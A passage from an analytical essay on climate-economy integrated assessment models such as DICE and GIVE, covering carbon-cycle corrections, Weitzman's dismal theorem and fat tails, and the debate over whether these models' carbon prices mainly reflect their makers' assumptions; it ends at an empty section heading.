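The cost of the 2°C target changed far more than the optimal price. Both 2°C runs assume lower emissions from land use and of gases other than CO2 than standard DICE-2016, which could not reach the target. So Nordhaus's view that 2°C was unattainable, which seemed to be an economic conclusion, came partly from a climate module that projected too much warming.

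The delay, an error about how fast the planet warms, also made the moral disagreement over discounting look bigger than it was. Dietz and colleagues replaced DICE-2016's values for time preference and inequality with Stern's when setting the carbon price. This raised the price by 68% with a delay of 112 years, but by only 50% with the correct timing.

### The repair

FAIR's saturation factor, α, stretches all the halving times in the curve for the pulse. Dietz and colleagues give the formula behind it, which sets the average share of a new pulse in the air over its first hundred years:

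$$\text{average share (\%)} = 34.4 + 4.165\,T + 0.019\,C$$

*T* is warming in degrees Celsius, and *C* is the carbon that the land and oceans have absorbed, in billions of tonnes. The average is about 34% in preindustrial conditions and about 62% with 3°C of warming and 800 billion tonnes absorbed. The repair needed little more than one extra equation and a number to solve for in each period.

DICE-2023 adopted FAIR's carbon cycle along with faster temperature equations. Fernández-Villaverde, Gillingham and Scheidegger (2024), in *Climate Change through the Lens of Macroeconomic Modeling*, describe this as implementing the fix that Dietz and colleagues had suggested in a 2020 working paper. The change followed within three years, which is quick by academic standards.

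The repair took much longer, however, when counted from the first objections. It came 66 years after Roger Revelle and Hans Suess described the saturation of the oceans in 1957, although DICE existed for only about half of that time. It came 17 years after the first comparison of IAMs that Calel and Stainforth cite, which dates from 2006. Barrage and Nordhaus explain that a simple way to model saturation became available only in the last decade, and FAIR dates from 2017. That is a reasonable excuse for not using the exact method sooner, but PAGE and FUND already had rougher versions of the feedback. It doesn't excuse the delay in correcting the timing of warming, which Folini and colleagues did without adding any equations.

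Even the repaired module is already out of date. DICE-2023 uses version 1.0 of FAIR, whereas *Climate uncertainty impacts on optimal mitigation pathways and social cost of carbon* (2023), which also joins FAIR to the DICE economy, uses version 2.1. Someone has to keep checking for updates, and each addition makes DICE harder to understand. Barrage and Nordhaus regret that it now has about two and a half times as many variables and equations as in 1992.

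### One number between physics and economics

DICE passes only one result of its climate calculations to the damage function, the average temperature of the Earth's surface in each period. Barrage and Nordhaus call this temperature a "reasonable sufficient statistic", meaning a summary that contains everything the next step needs. They acknowledge that it ignores the speed of warming and captures slow, cumulative effects such as sea-level rise only indirectly.

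It also leaves out where the warming happens. Suppose damage rises with the square of local temperature, and half the world's economy warms by 2°C and the other half by 4°C. The average of the squares is 10, but the square of the 3°C average is 9, so a modeller who uses the average underestimates the damage by a tenth. A damage function fitted to global temperature can correct for this error through its coefficient as long as the pattern of warming stays the same. If the Atlantic's circulation collapsed, parts of the world could cool while others kept warming, and the old coefficient would no longer fit.

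Economists can recover some of the lost detail with "pattern scaling". They use large climate models to estimate how the temperature in each place usually changes with the global average, for areas as small as one degree of latitude by one degree of longitude. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues recommend it for models with many regions because it takes almost no computing time. But it can only reproduce patterns that the large models contain, and it estimates local averages, which don't show heatwaves. Bilal and Känzig attributed about half of their damage estimate to extreme weather, so extremes may cause more damage than anything else that DICE's single number leaves out.

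### Sound parts, wrong total

Passing more numbers between modules would not remove every error. Even if each module is correct, the total can be wrong if the modules depend on something in common.

Suppose two futures are equally likely. Income per person grows by 1% a year in one and by 3% in the other, so after a century people are 2.7 or 19.2 times as rich as today. Warming then costs them 1% of their income in either future. That loss equals 2.7% of today's income in the slow future and 19.2% in the fast one, so a team of damage specialists correctly reports an average loss of 11% of today's income.

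A separate team works on discounting. It sets the pure rate of time preference at zero and the elasticity of marginal utility at 1, so a dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. A dollar in a hundred years is then worth 37 cents today in the slow future and 5 cents in the fast one, and the team correctly reports an average of 21 cents.

Multiplying the two averages gives a present value of 2.3% of today's income. The right answer is 1%, because the large loss always comes with the small discount factor: 2.7% × 0.37 is 1%, and so is 19.2% × 0.052. In general, for a loss *X* and a discount factor *Y*,

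$$\text{average}(XY) = \text{average}(X) \times \text{average}(Y) + \text{covariance}(X, Y)$$

The covariance, which measures how much the two move together, is −1.3% of today's income here, and no one asked either team for it. Even if reviewers approved both reports, the carbon price would still be more than twice what it should be.

After a pulse of carbon dioxide, the ocean keeps warming for centuries, which tends to raise the global temperature, and keeps absorbing carbon, which tends to lower it. Climate scientists think these effects nearly cancel because the same mixing of surface and deep water controls both, and this is why warming stays almost flat after its early peak. A modeller who took the heat equations from one source and the carbon equations from another could lose this cancellation even if both sets were correct.

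Modellers can also create correlations that shouldn't exist. Calel and Stainforth found that climate sensitivity and heat capacity, which depend on largely unrelated physical processes, had a correlation of 0.9 in FUND and −0.3 in PAGE. Both correlations were side effects of how the modellers had calculated other quantities.

Moving a module to a new model can also introduce errors. The economic model by Golosov and colleagues assumes that warming follows emissions with no delay, which is crude but came closer to the large climate models' timing than the other economic models did. When Dietz and colleagues put the module into DICE-2016, however, the combined model started too warm and could not limit warming to 2°C. They call the high starting temperature an artefact of combining instant warming with DICE's fixed path for other greenhouse gases.

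### Who answers for the joints?

The National Academies' *Valuing Climate Damages* (2017), written by a committee advising the US government, made the best-known proposal for keeping specialists in charge of their own subjects. It recommended dividing the calculation of the carbon price into four modules: population, output and emissions; climate; damages; and discounting. Each module would draw on the relevant disciplines and include a statement of its uncertainty, and it could be reviewed and replaced without rebuilding the others. The government would update the whole calculation about every five years.

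This would have caught much of what went wrong in DICE. The National Academies' *Assessment of Approaches to Updating the Social Cost of Carbon* (2016) had already outlined tests that compare simple climate modules with the large models. Dietz and colleagues took both their experiments from its recommendations.

GIVE, the model with an average carbon price of $185, follows the modular plan. Its population projections come from statisticians, and its projections of growth and emissions combine statistical work with surveys of specialists. FAIR provides the climate projections, and the estimates of damage to health, farming, energy use and coasts come from separate bodies of research. The modellers run GIVE thousands of times with different values for the uncertain quantities and average the results. As *Carbon Dioxide as a Risky Asset* (2024) points out, they did not use it to look for an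 optimal policy, so GIVE answers a narrower question than DICE does.

GIVE accounts for some of the links between its components. In each run, the discount rate depends on that run's economic growth, which avoids the error in the example with two futures. The specialists on emissions were also asked how their answers would change if the economy grew faster or slower. Asking about the link between two components, as well as about the components themselves, is a good method for any composite question.

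GIVE also leaves out other links. Climate damage doesn't slow later growth or change later emissions, and the model adds up the four kinds of damage separately. If a drought ruined harvests and left people too poor to protect themselves from heat, GIVE would count the lost crops and the deaths as unrelated losses. Deaths and farming make up $174 of the $185, so a link between these two could matter a great deal.

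Specialists in health and farming can each defend their own part of that figure, but neither group is responsible for the link. In practice that responsibility falls on whoever connects the modules. The work needs people who understand several fields well enough to notice when two modules rely on the same ocean or the same growth rate. There are such people. Calel and Stainforth come from public policy and physics, and Folini is a climate scientist who worked with economists. Some expertise in joining fields does seem to exist, as Parson hoped, and people who have it found mistakes that specialists working separately had missed for years.

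But the auditors could check the whole chain from emissions to warming against something more detailed, which isn't possible elsewhere in the model, because Earth scientists had already built large models in which the same ocean absorbs both heat and carbon. No one has a trusted large model of the chain from warming to harvests, deaths, prices and growth, so reviewers of that part have to rely on argument and the short stretches of history they can find.

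## What happens when the worst case dominates the answer?

At 6°C of warming, the damage equation in DICE-2023 gives a loss of 12.5% of world output. If output would otherwise grow by 2% a year, this loss would leave the world economy after a century at 6.3 times its present size instead of 7.2 times, equivalent to growth of about 1.9% a year. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman (2010), in *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages*, cites a survey that makes this loss look far too mild. In the survey, 52 experts assessed five possible tipping points, thresholds beyond which part of the climate system, such as the Greenland ice sheet or the Amazon rainforest, changes greatly. At 6°C, they expected the world to pass about three of the five.

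Barrage and Nordhaus warn against using the equation above 4°C, which their scenarios don't exceed in the first hundred years. But DICE runs for several centuries, so it has to include some estimate of damages for whatever temperatures come later.

### Two curves that agree at low temperatures

Weitzman proposed a different curve. If *T* is warming in degrees, the share of consumption left after climate damage is

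$$\frac{1}{1 + (T/20.46)^2 + (T/6.081)^{6.754}}$$

Without the last term, this is the damage function from the 2008 version of DICE. That term is tiny at low temperatures and enormous at high ones. Weitzman chose its two numbers so that half of consumption would be left at 6°C and 1% at 12°C. He picked 12°C because a study of heat stress estimated that, at 11 to 12°C of warming, more than half of today's population would live in places where, at least once a year, the heat would probably kill people after about six hours.

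| Warming | Loss in DICE, 2008 version | Loss in DICE-2023 | Loss on Weitzman's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 1% | 1.4% | 1% |
| 3°C | 2% | 3.1% | 2.9% |
| 4°C | 4% | 5.5% | 9% |
| 6°C | 8% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 10°C | 19% | 35% | 97% |

Weitzman's damage function gives a slightly smaller loss than DICE-2023 at 3°C, but a loss four times as large at 6°C. No data could show which curve is right. Economists can study a history of little more than 1°C of warming, where both curves give losses well below 1%, and even the IMF's growth forecasts miss by about 6%. Weitzman doesn't claim to have better evidence than Nordhaus, and writes that "all damage functions are made up", especially for extreme situations.

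### The dismal theorem

The chance of reaching such temperatures is just as hard to estimate. *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2011) compares two probability distributions for climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide. Both give a 50% chance that it exceeds 3°C and a 15% chance that it exceeds 4.5°C. One has the thin tail of a bell curve and gives a less than one-in-a-million chance of exceeding 10°C. The other has a fat tail, meaning that the probability falls more slowly at extreme values, and gives a 1.4% chance of exceeding 10°C.

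Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, gave a general reason to expect fat tails, and drew an alarming conclusion that he called the dismal theorem. A simple version goes as follows:

1. The future growth of consumption follows a bell curve, but nobody knows how wide the curve is. People have to estimate its width from a limited number of observations.
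2. Allowing for errors in that estimate fattens the tail. If we knew the width exactly, the chance of a result six standard deviations below the average would be one in a billion. If we had to estimate the width from ten observations, it would be about one in 15,000. More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number makes it as thin as the bell curve's.
3. Marginal utility, the value of a little extra consumption, rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. With an elasticity of 2, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone whose consumption has fallen by 90%, and a million times as much after a fall of 99.9%.
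4. Far enough into the tail, marginal utility rises faster than the probability falls. The average over all possible futures is therefore infinite, and people today should be willing to give up any amount for one guaranteed unit of consumption in that future.

A toy case shows how suddenly the average becomes infinite. Set today's consumption at 1, and suppose that the chance of future consumption falling below a fraction *c* of it is *c* to the power *k*. A smaller *k* means a fatter tail. With an elasticity of 2, expected marginal utility is

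$$\int_0^1 c^{-2} \times k\,c^{k-1}\,dc = \frac{k}{k-2} \quad \text{for } k > 2$$

| *k* | Chance of losing more than 90% of consumption | Expected marginal utility |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1% | 3 |
| 2.1 | 0.8% | 21 |
| 2 | 1% | Infinite |

At *k* = 3, a guaranteed dollar in the future is worth three times as much as a dollar today, leaving aside time preference. Moving from the second row to the third raises the chance of a near-total loss only from 0.8% to 1%, but it raises the value of that future dollar from 21 to infinity. Nobody could measure such a small difference in the chance of an event that has never happened.

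### Nordhaus's objections

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, points out that the theorem holds only if marginal utility rises without limit and the tail is fat enough for the chosen elasticity. In the toy case, the average is infinite only if the elasticity is at least *k*.

Unlimited marginal utility has absurd consequences. Suppose we could deflect an asteroid for $10 trillion. The theorem's utility function implies that we should pay even if the chance of a collision were one in 10 to the power of a million. Robert Pindyck also rejects unlimited marginal utility, and has argued that if it is limited, a thin tail can sometimes justify more spending than a fat one.

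Weitzman expected this objection and put a floor under consumption. He based the floor on the value of a statistical life, which is what people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, divided by the size of the reduction. If a life is worth 100 years of consumption and the elasticity is 2, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption. The end of civilisation might be worse than the sum of the individual deaths, so he also tried 1,000 years per person. To avoid a 0.5% chance of such an end, people should then give up 83% of their consumption. By the same formula, they should give up 33% if the value is 100 years. Both answers are finite, but they are very far apart, and we don't know what civilisation is worth. DICE can't help, because its population follows a fixed path that no disaster can change. (Economic models of AI that allow for human extinction face the same problem.)

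Nordhaus also looked for fat tails in economic history, using data on 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Output per person fell by more than half in about 1% of cases, usually because of wars or turmoil in commodity prices. For all falls of at least 15%, he estimated an exponent of about 4.2. He concluded that with an exponent of 3, the average would be infinite only if the elasticity were at least 4, which is higher than economists usually observe.

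This evidence is weaker than it looks. The exponent he estimated describes the chance of falling below a given level, like *k* in the toy case, so the threshold should be 3, not 4. For falls of more than 70%, his estimate was only 2.4, give or take 0.75. With that exponent, the elasticity of 3 used in Weitzman's 2010 calculations would make the average infinite. On the other hand, the most extreme cases all come from Liberia, and one country's collapse is weak evidence about a global one. Liberia could receive aid from abroad, which would be impossible if the whole world collapsed.

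Nordhaus also objects that the theorem contains no policies. If nothing could stop the worst asteroids, they would not affect how much to spend on stopping smaller ones. A government needs to know how much each policy would reduce the risk of catastrophe, not just how bad the catastrophe would be. Weitzman largely accepts this. He wants economists to ask what it costs to make the tail thinner, and to count the risks of the remedies too, such as the side effects of cooling the planet artificially.

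Weitzman and Nordhaus also disagreed about how likely extreme warming is. Weitzman took 22 studies of climate sensitivity and found the level that each gave a 5% chance of exceeding. The average of these levels was 7°C. Nordhaus replied that this method ignores the studies' combined evidence. In his example, one study estimates an average from ten observations and another from 10,000. Averaging their upper limits gives 0.36, while pooling the data gives 0.02. He also used temperatures and carbon dioxide levels from an Antarctic ice core to argue that climate sensitivity is no higher than about 12°C.

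### What is left without the infinity

Weitzman came to call infinity "a side show". He thought the lasting problem was that even a finite answer depends on details of the tail that nobody can check. His 2010 calculations illustrate this. They assume that greenhouse gases stabilise at the equivalent of 750 parts per million of carbon dioxide, compared with 280 before industrialisation, and that all the damage arrives at once in 150 years. The discount rate is 6%, and warming can't exceed 18°C. On these assumptions, people should give up 42% of their consumption for ever to avoid the warming. The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects that figure.

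| Changed assumption | Share of consumption worth giving up |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| 2008 DICE damage function | About 0% |
| Thin tail for climate sensitivity | 19% |
| Fat tail for climate sensitivity | 73% |
| Warming can't exceed 12°C | 9% |
| Warming can't exceed 24°C | 62% |
| Elasticity of 2 instead of 3 | 12% |
| Elasticity of 4 instead of 3 | 78% |

The answer depends heavily on the maximum warming assumed. Raising the maximum from 12 to 24°C increases the answer from 9% to 62%, even though the chance of more than 12°C is only 0.4% on the main assumptions. Nordhaus's ice-core argument therefore matters a great deal if it is right, but it is a single estimate from one record.

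The same calculations count against one of Weitzman's claims, that uncertainty about catastrophe can easily matter more than discounting. His main case sets the pure rate of time preference at zero. With the values Nordhaus used in 2008, a time preference of 1.5% and an elasticity of 2, the answer falls to about 1%, even on Weitzman's damage curve. So the ethical dispute about discounting remains, and the tail adds a second reason to disagree.

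Weitzman thinks that policy should lean towards caution anyway. If two equally credible advisers disagree about whether to insure your house against fire, you should lean towards insuring it, because losing an uninsured house is much worse than paying for insurance you didn't need. I think this is the most persuasive part of the argument, but it doesn't tell a government how much to spend. Weitzman also lists biotechnology, nanotechnology, asteroids, pandemics, nuclear proliferation and "runaway rogue computers" as possible sources of catastrophe, and we can't spend most of our income on each. He ranks climate change above the rest partly because we know so little about extreme warming, whereas astronomers know roughly how often large asteroids hit the Earth. He admits that this ranking may be "little more than raw intuition".

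Better climate science may not settle the matter. The IPCC's latest assessment narrowed the likely range for climate sensitivity. In *Beliefs, evidence, and climate action*, Freeman, Groom and colleagues find that this could strengthen the case for action among policymakers whom the previous assessment had not persuaded, although a narrower range seems at first to weaken it. Someone who expects little warming has more reason to move towards the scientists' estimate when it is more precise.

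### Putting a price on tipping points

Another response is to estimate the cost of specific catastrophes. Simon Dietz and three co-authors did this for climate tipping points in 2021, and Barrage and Nordhaus used their result to add 1% of output to the damage at 3°C. Because DICE squares the temperature, this addition rises to 4% of output at 6°C. The experts in the survey expected about three major tipping points at that temperature.

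Keen and co-authors objected that losses this small can't be reconciled with the scientific literature on tipping points. Dietz and co-authors replied that their estimates were informative even if they were probably a lower bound. That is a fair defence of the study, since leaving tipping points out amounts to assuming they do no damage. But DICE uses the figure as a best estimate, and if it is a lower bound, the model's optimal level of warming will be too high. Barrage and Nordhaus acknowledge that their function may also omit sudden damage at 1.5 or 2°C that the study didn't cover.

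### Why more simulations don't solve the problem

Modellers often deal with uncertainty by averaging thousands of runs, each with randomly drawn values for the uncertain numbers. This is called Monte Carlo simulation, and GIVE uses it.

If the tail is fat, the average depends on cases that rarely occur. In the toy case with *k* = 2.1, the right answer is 21, but nearly two thirds of that comes from the worst ten-thousandth of cases. A modeller who runs 10,000 simulations should expect about one such case, and will usually get an answer below 10. Weitzman therefore recommends drawing many more of the worst scenarios, including some in which the world loses 99% of its consumption.

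This helps only if the modeller has the right distribution to draw from. Pindyck (2015), in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, says that nobody has it. He had earlier found that three plausible distributions for warming, with the same mean and variance, implied very different amounts worth paying to avoid it. The equations may be wrong too. If damage rises with the cube of temperature, drawing thousands of random coefficients for a squared curve will never reveal that.

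GIVE's range of $44 to $413 a tonne shows how much the uncertainties its makers included could matter, so Pindyck goes too far in concluding that such simulations teach us nothing. However, the range doesn't cover structural uncertainty, which is doubt about the equations themselves.

*Characterizing and Dealing With Uncertainty* (Morgan, 2003) illustrates how much an IAM's results can depend on its equations. Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, helped to build ICAM, an IAM that lets users change the equations as well as the numbers. The chance that a particular carbon tax would do more good than harm ranged from 15% to 95%, depending on the equations. Another exercise ran 400 simulations on each of nine versions of ICAM, which differed on questions such as whether companies find new oil and gas, and whether clean technology gets cheaper with experience. The average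 cost of cutting emissions ranged from 0.05% to 0.48% of welfare. Someone who had used only one version would have reported the spread around its average and missed the differences between versions.

In a 1999 article, Morgan and three colleagues argued that the standard tools of policy analysis often fail for problems as large as climate change. They listed six assumptions behind these tools:

- a single public decision maker faces a single problem;
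- the effects are of manageable size, so analysts can value them as small changes to the world as it is;
- people's values are known and fixed, and the best policy maximises expected utility;
- conventional discounting describes how people compare the present with the future;
- uncertainty is modest;
- the system is roughly linear, so that doubling a cause doubles its effect.

These assumptions are reasonable when a city is deciding whether to build a bypass. DICE makes most of them, though it doesn't assume that the system is linear. A catastrophe violates at least two of the assumptions, because its effects are large and its probability is unknown.

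Morgan and his colleagues gave up looking for the optimal policy. They programmed simulated decision makers to observe the world, make a forecast, choose a policy and reconsider it a few years later. They tested simple strategies across many versions of ICAM to find one that did well in most of them. The best strategy was to track and try to control the concentration of greenhouse gases in the air, instead of emissions or temperature. For the distant future, they suggested replacing the detailed model with a rough one, and eventually with upper and lower limits and no best estimate. Analysts would still have to judge when to switch, but they would no longer have to give a precise figure for damage at 6°C.

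## Do the models only return what their makers put in?

In 1997 the climatologist Stephen Schneider asked whether IAMs were a transparent, rational tool for making policy or an opaque screen that hid value judgements. Robert Pindyck later firmly took the second view, and *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?* (Pindyck, 2013) answers the question in its title with "Very little".

Pindyck's main example is the gap between Nordhaus's and Stern's carbon prices. In the late 2000s, Nordhaus's work implied a price of about $20 a tonne or less, and Stern's implied more than $200. Pindyck argues that swapping their inputs would have given Stern a low price and Nordhaus a much higher one, so the choice of model had little to do with the gap. Modellers can choose the discount rate, the damage function and much else, and what counts as a reasonable choice is "very much in the eye of the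 modeler".

In the 2015 working paper, Pindyck says the early versions of DICE were valuable for teaching because they helped economists see how emissions, temperature and output are connected. He objects to using such models to find the best policy or the right price. He compares their appeal to that of the "Limits to Growth" models of the early 1970s, which projected that the world would run out of raw materials and become poor. Those models ignored that rising prices make people use less of a material and look for substitutes. Nordhaus was one of the economists who pointed out how little substance they had. People trusted them anyway, because solving them took a computer. Pindyck doesn't think IAMs are as bad as that, since their developers try to use climate science and economics, but he thinks they gain undeserved authority in the same way.

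Philosophers have made similar criticisms. Frisch (2013), in *Modeling climate policies*, argues that IAMs depend on conjectures about how economies will respond to climates nobody has experienced, on simplifications that no evidence supports, and on the modeller's own values. He concludes that they may be useful as "toy models" but that using them to find an optimal policy is "highly problematic".

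### Three claims in one

People who complain that a model only returns what its maker put in are making three claims: that the output follows from the inputs, that evidence doesn't determine the inputs, and that the modeller's choices therefore decide the result.

The models' output does follow from their inputs, but so does the conclusion of any deduction, and people still learn something by proving theorems from the axioms of geometry. The calculation is useful if people learn something from it that they couldn't easily have seen for themselves. For the social cost of carbon, they learn less than one might hope. A few lines of arithmetic come within about 10% of DICE's price at discount rates of 3% and above, which supports Pindyck's remark that the model is "almost a distraction" once someone has chosen the discount rate.

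Other results are harder to guess. Barrage and Nordhaus found that aiming for 2°C would reduce the present value of consumption by only about 0.2% compared with their optimal policy, a figure they didn't put into their model. Correcting the climate module of DICE-2016 cut the starting carbon price for the cheapest route to 2°C by two thirds, and nobody could have seen that by looking at the model's equations.

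Evidence constrains the inputs to some modules more than others. Pindyck's statement that there is "no theory and no data" behind the damage function is too strong. Metcalf and Stock (2017), in *Integrated Assessment Models and the Social Cost of Carbon*, describe a study that combined property values, elevation maps and hurricane tracks to estimate what higher seas and stronger storms would cost the American East Coast. Other researchers have measured the effect of heat on health, crime and worker productivity. This work rules out some damage functions, such as one with no damage at all, but is consistent with many others.

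Pindyck was also too pessimistic about climate sensitivity. In 2013 he suggested that the feedbacks that determine it might be unknowable, and two years later he cited work showing that uncertainty about it had grown. The IPCC's latest assessment then narrowed the likely range. Evidence could not settle the pure rate of time preference in the same way, because choosing that rate is a moral judgment.

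Researchers can partly test whether the modeller's choices decide the result, for example by changing those choices and seeing how the result changes.

### Replacing DICE's inputs in turn

Hänsel and colleagues did this with DICE-2016. The table gives the optimal warming in 2100 after each of their updates.

| Version of DICE | Optimal warming in 2100 |
|---|---|
| DICE-2016 | 3.5°C |
| With updated climate equations | Just under 3°C |
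| With updated damage function as well | 2.2°C |
| With specialists' discounting as well: median path | 2.0°C |
| With specialists' discounting as well: median values | 1.7°C |

The last two rows summarise the same survey of 173 specialists in different ways. For the median path, Hänsel and colleagues ran the model once for each specialist and took the middle result at each date. For the median values, they ran the model once, using the middle answer for each of the two discounting parameters. Voting theory provides a justification for both methods. Under certain assumptions, the specialists would choose the median path if they voted on the temperature for a given date, and the median values if they voted on the two parameters.

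Ethics can matter more than the table suggests, because the effect of changing the discounting depends on the order of the changes. In the table's order, changing the discounting to the median path lowers optimal warming by only 0.2°C, out of a total fall of 1.5°C. When Hänsel and colleagues changed only the discounting in the original DICE, optimal warming fell by 0.5°C with the median path and by 1.1°C with the median values.

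| Specialists' discounting | Total fall | Due to discounting if changed last | Due to discounting if changed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median path | 1.5°C | 0.2°C (13%) | 0.5°C (33%) |
| Median values | 1.8°C | 0.5°C (28%) | 1.1°C (61%) |

The order matters because the changes overlap. When damage is high, the recommended cuts in emissions are already deep, so a low discount rate adds less. Neither order is more correct than the other, so a reasonable compromise is to average the two results. The average attributes about a quarter of the fall to discounting with the median path and a little under half with the median values.

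Only part of the rest is settled fact. The updated climate equations, which account for about 0.5°C, corrected errors that several teams had found, and Barrage and Nordhaus later adopted the same carbon cycle. The evidence is much weaker for the damage function, which accounts for about 0.8°C, the largest single step. Hänsel and colleagues used Howard and Sterner's estimate that 3°C of warming would cost 6.7% of world output, compared with 2.1% in DICE-2016. That estimate includes a 25% markup for harms to things that people don't buy and sell. A few years later, Barrage and Nordhaus reviewed the literature and chose 3.1%. The true loss at 3°C is mostly a factual matter, but two competent teams disagreed about it by about a factor of two.

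With the median path, and with the changes made in the order Hänsel and colleagues used, about a third of the fall came from well-established science, about half from a disputed estimate, and the rest from value judgements. This partly supports Pindyck, because evidence did not determine the input that mattered most. But that input was an estimate of harm, so the result gives little support to the suspicion that Nordhaus's 3.5°C was mainly a moral opinion.

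Hänsel and colleagues then assumed lower emissions of other greenhouse gases, allowed large-scale removal of carbon dioxide from 2050, and limited how fast the world could cut emissions. With all the updates, optimal warming was 2.0°C even with Nordhaus's discounting. Someone who shares all of Nordhaus's values could therefore support the upper Paris target. However, the lower path for other gases came from a scenario in which governments pursue a strict climate target. Because that path is fixed in advance, DICE leaves out the cost of those cuts, and some of the fall in optimal warming comes from an assumption about policy.

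Value judgements matter much more for the carbon price. The original DICE gave $39 a tonne for 2020. With all the updates and Nordhaus's discounting, it gave $82. Replacing his discounting with the specialists' median path raised the price to $101, and replacing it with their median values raised it to $208. Two defensible ways of summarising one survey gave prices that differed by a factor of two. Across the middle 95% of the specialists, the price ranged from $17 to $520 with the same physics and damage function.

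The price varies much more than the temperature, probably because moderately different prices all lead to similar policies in the end. Even at Nordhaus's $82, carbon dioxide emissions in the updated model reach zero by 2090, compared with 2080 for the median path. A government can therefore learn something from DICE about roughly how much warming to allow without first settling the ethical questions, but it can't get a price for a regulation that way.

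The effect of a factual correction can also depend on value judgements. The improved carbon cycle lowered the optimal warming under Nordhaus's discounting but raised it under the specialists' median values. A climate scientist who supplied the better equations could not have said which way they would move the recommendation without knowing how much weight the modeller gave to future generations.

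### Thirty years of revisions

The history of DICE is another test, because Nordhaus built or helped to build every version. In the DICE-2023 working paper, the social cost of carbon rises from $18 in the 1992 version to $61 in the 2023 version. Nordhaus's earlier comparison shows a rise from $5 to $31 over 25 years, starting from a much lower figure for the same 1992 model. The estimate clearly rose, but the size of the rise is uncertain because inflation explains only a little of the difference between the two 1992 figures.

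Later versions of Nordhaus's model undermined his earlier advice, and the optimal warming fell from 3.5°C to 2.6°C between the last two. If he had been choosing inputs to defend a policy he favoured, the carbon price would probably have stayed about the same.

But a substantial part of the rise came from a lower discount rate, which followed the fall in market interest rates, rather than from evidence about the climate. Pindyck puts Nordhaus's discount rate in 2008 at about 5.5%, while the rate in the DICE-2023 working paper averages 3.9%. In that paper, a rate of 5% gives a price of $33 under the best policy, compared with $53 at the standard settings.

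The US government's own estimates provide a cleaner comparison. In 2010 an interagency working group ran DICE, FUND and PAGE with five scenarios for population, growth and emissions. For each discount rate, the group ran each combination of model and scenario 10,000 times with different values for climate sensitivity, and it averaged all 150,000 results. It repeated the exercise when the modellers updated their models. Metcalf and Stock report these average prices for a tonne emitted in 2020:

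| Discount rate | 2010 estimate | 2016 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $7 | $12 |
| 3% | $26 | $42 |
| 2.5% | $42 | $62 |

At a fixed discount rate of 3%, the price rose by more than 60%, mostly because of new damage functions and better modeling of sea-level rise. So the price can change a lot without any change in values. But in the 2016 estimates, lowering the discount rate from 5% to 2.5% multiplies the price by five.

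Modellers also have less freedom than Pindyck implies. For *Modeling climate change impacts at the science-policy boundary* (2017), Beck interviewed IAM developers and observed them at work. Theory and evidence influenced their choices, but so did technical limits, scarce resources, career considerations, politics and inertia. Beck also argues that past choices tend to become the standard by which people judge new ones. The developers acknowledged that some of their choices were partly moral. Beck accepts much of the critics' account of how IAMs are built but still finds the models "useful, albeit imperfect", on the grounds that no scientific model is free of such choices.

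If Beck is right, the main danger may be conformity. Inertia makes everyone's results look alike, so it is harder to notice than a modeller freely choosing an answer, which would produce results that clashed with other people's.

### When models agree

Current models give similar estimates of the social cost of carbon. At a near-term discount rate of 2%, the estimate is $176 in DICE and $185 in GIVE, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) arrived at $190 in 2023. DICE and GIVE estimate damage in different ways, so their agreement suggests that how a modeller arranges the evidence makes little difference to the result.

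Because the estimates aren't independent, their agreement is much weaker support for the price itself than it would otherwise be. The EPA averaged results from three sets of damage estimates, one of which was GIVE's, so its figure was bound to be fairly close to GIVE's. DICE and GIVE both use versions of the FAIR climate model. DICE's damage coefficient comes largely from a synthesis of published studies that draw on each other.

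This had already caused trouble in DICE-2016. Nordhaus fitted its damage function to 36 published estimates and treated each as separate evidence. Hänsel and colleagues point out that several came from the same small group of authors, and that Howard and Sterner found duplicates among the estimates that biased the result. The US government's early prices relied on the work of even fewer people. Howard and Sylvan note that just four economists had developed the three models behind those prices.

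A formula shows how much shared errors matter. Suppose *n* estimates each have a typical error of *s*, and the correlation between any two errors is *c*. The typical error of their average is

$$s\sqrt{c + \frac{1-c}{n}}$$

If ten estimates are independent, *c* is zero and their average has about a third of a single estimate's error. If the correlation is 0.5, the average has about three quarters of a single estimate's error, and adding more estimates can't bring that below 71%. The close match between DICE, GIVE and the EPA would look the same in either case.

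The agreement is also fairly new. In the government's 2010 exercise, FUND gave considerably lower prices than the other two models, and in the 2013 update it was lower in every scenario at every discount rate. Metcalf and Stock call the differences "striking" and complain that the working group averaged the models without explaining why their results differed. These differences count against Pindyck's claim that the choice of model is largely irrelevant. Estimates still differ today. Bilal and Känzig's damage estimate implies a price above $1,200, well over twice what DICE-2023 gives even at a discount rate of 1%.

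### Somebody has to set a number

The best defence of the models starts from what happens without them. In 2006 the American agency that sets fuel economy standards decided that the harm from carbon dioxide was too uncertain to value and left it out of its calculations, which was the same as setting the price at zero. A federal appeals court rejected the decision in 2008, because the agency's own evidence showed that the value of cutting emissions was "certainly not zero". The agency then proposed $7 a tonne. According to Metcalf and Stock, this was the average of $14, an estimate of the global benefits, and zero, a low estimate of the benefits to the United States alone.

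The $7 contained judgements about damage, future generations and foreigners, just as a price from DICE does. An outsider who disagreed with one of those judgements had no equation to correct, whereas anyone who doubts DICE's damage function can replace it and see how much the price changes.

Metcalf and Stock also report that John Weyant, a Stanford modeller, attributes most of the uncertainty in IAMs to gaps in scientific and economic knowledge, not faults in the models. Abandoning the models wouldn't fill those gaps. Metcalf and Stock want the government to treat the price as the current result of a process with regular updates and outside review, because many of the uncertainties won't be resolved before the decisions that depend on them are made.

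Pindyck replies that a bad model is better than none only if people are honest about its limits, and that its users often aren't. A regulator who sees $42 in an official table may not learn that the working group picked 3% as a discount rate all its members could accept. This is a fair criticism of how people present the models, but it seems a weaker reason to abandon them, since someone can hide just as many judgements in a number that came from no model. The defence of the models shows only that a government needs an explicit and correctable method for setting a price, and that method doesn't have to be an IAM.

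### Pindyck's alternative

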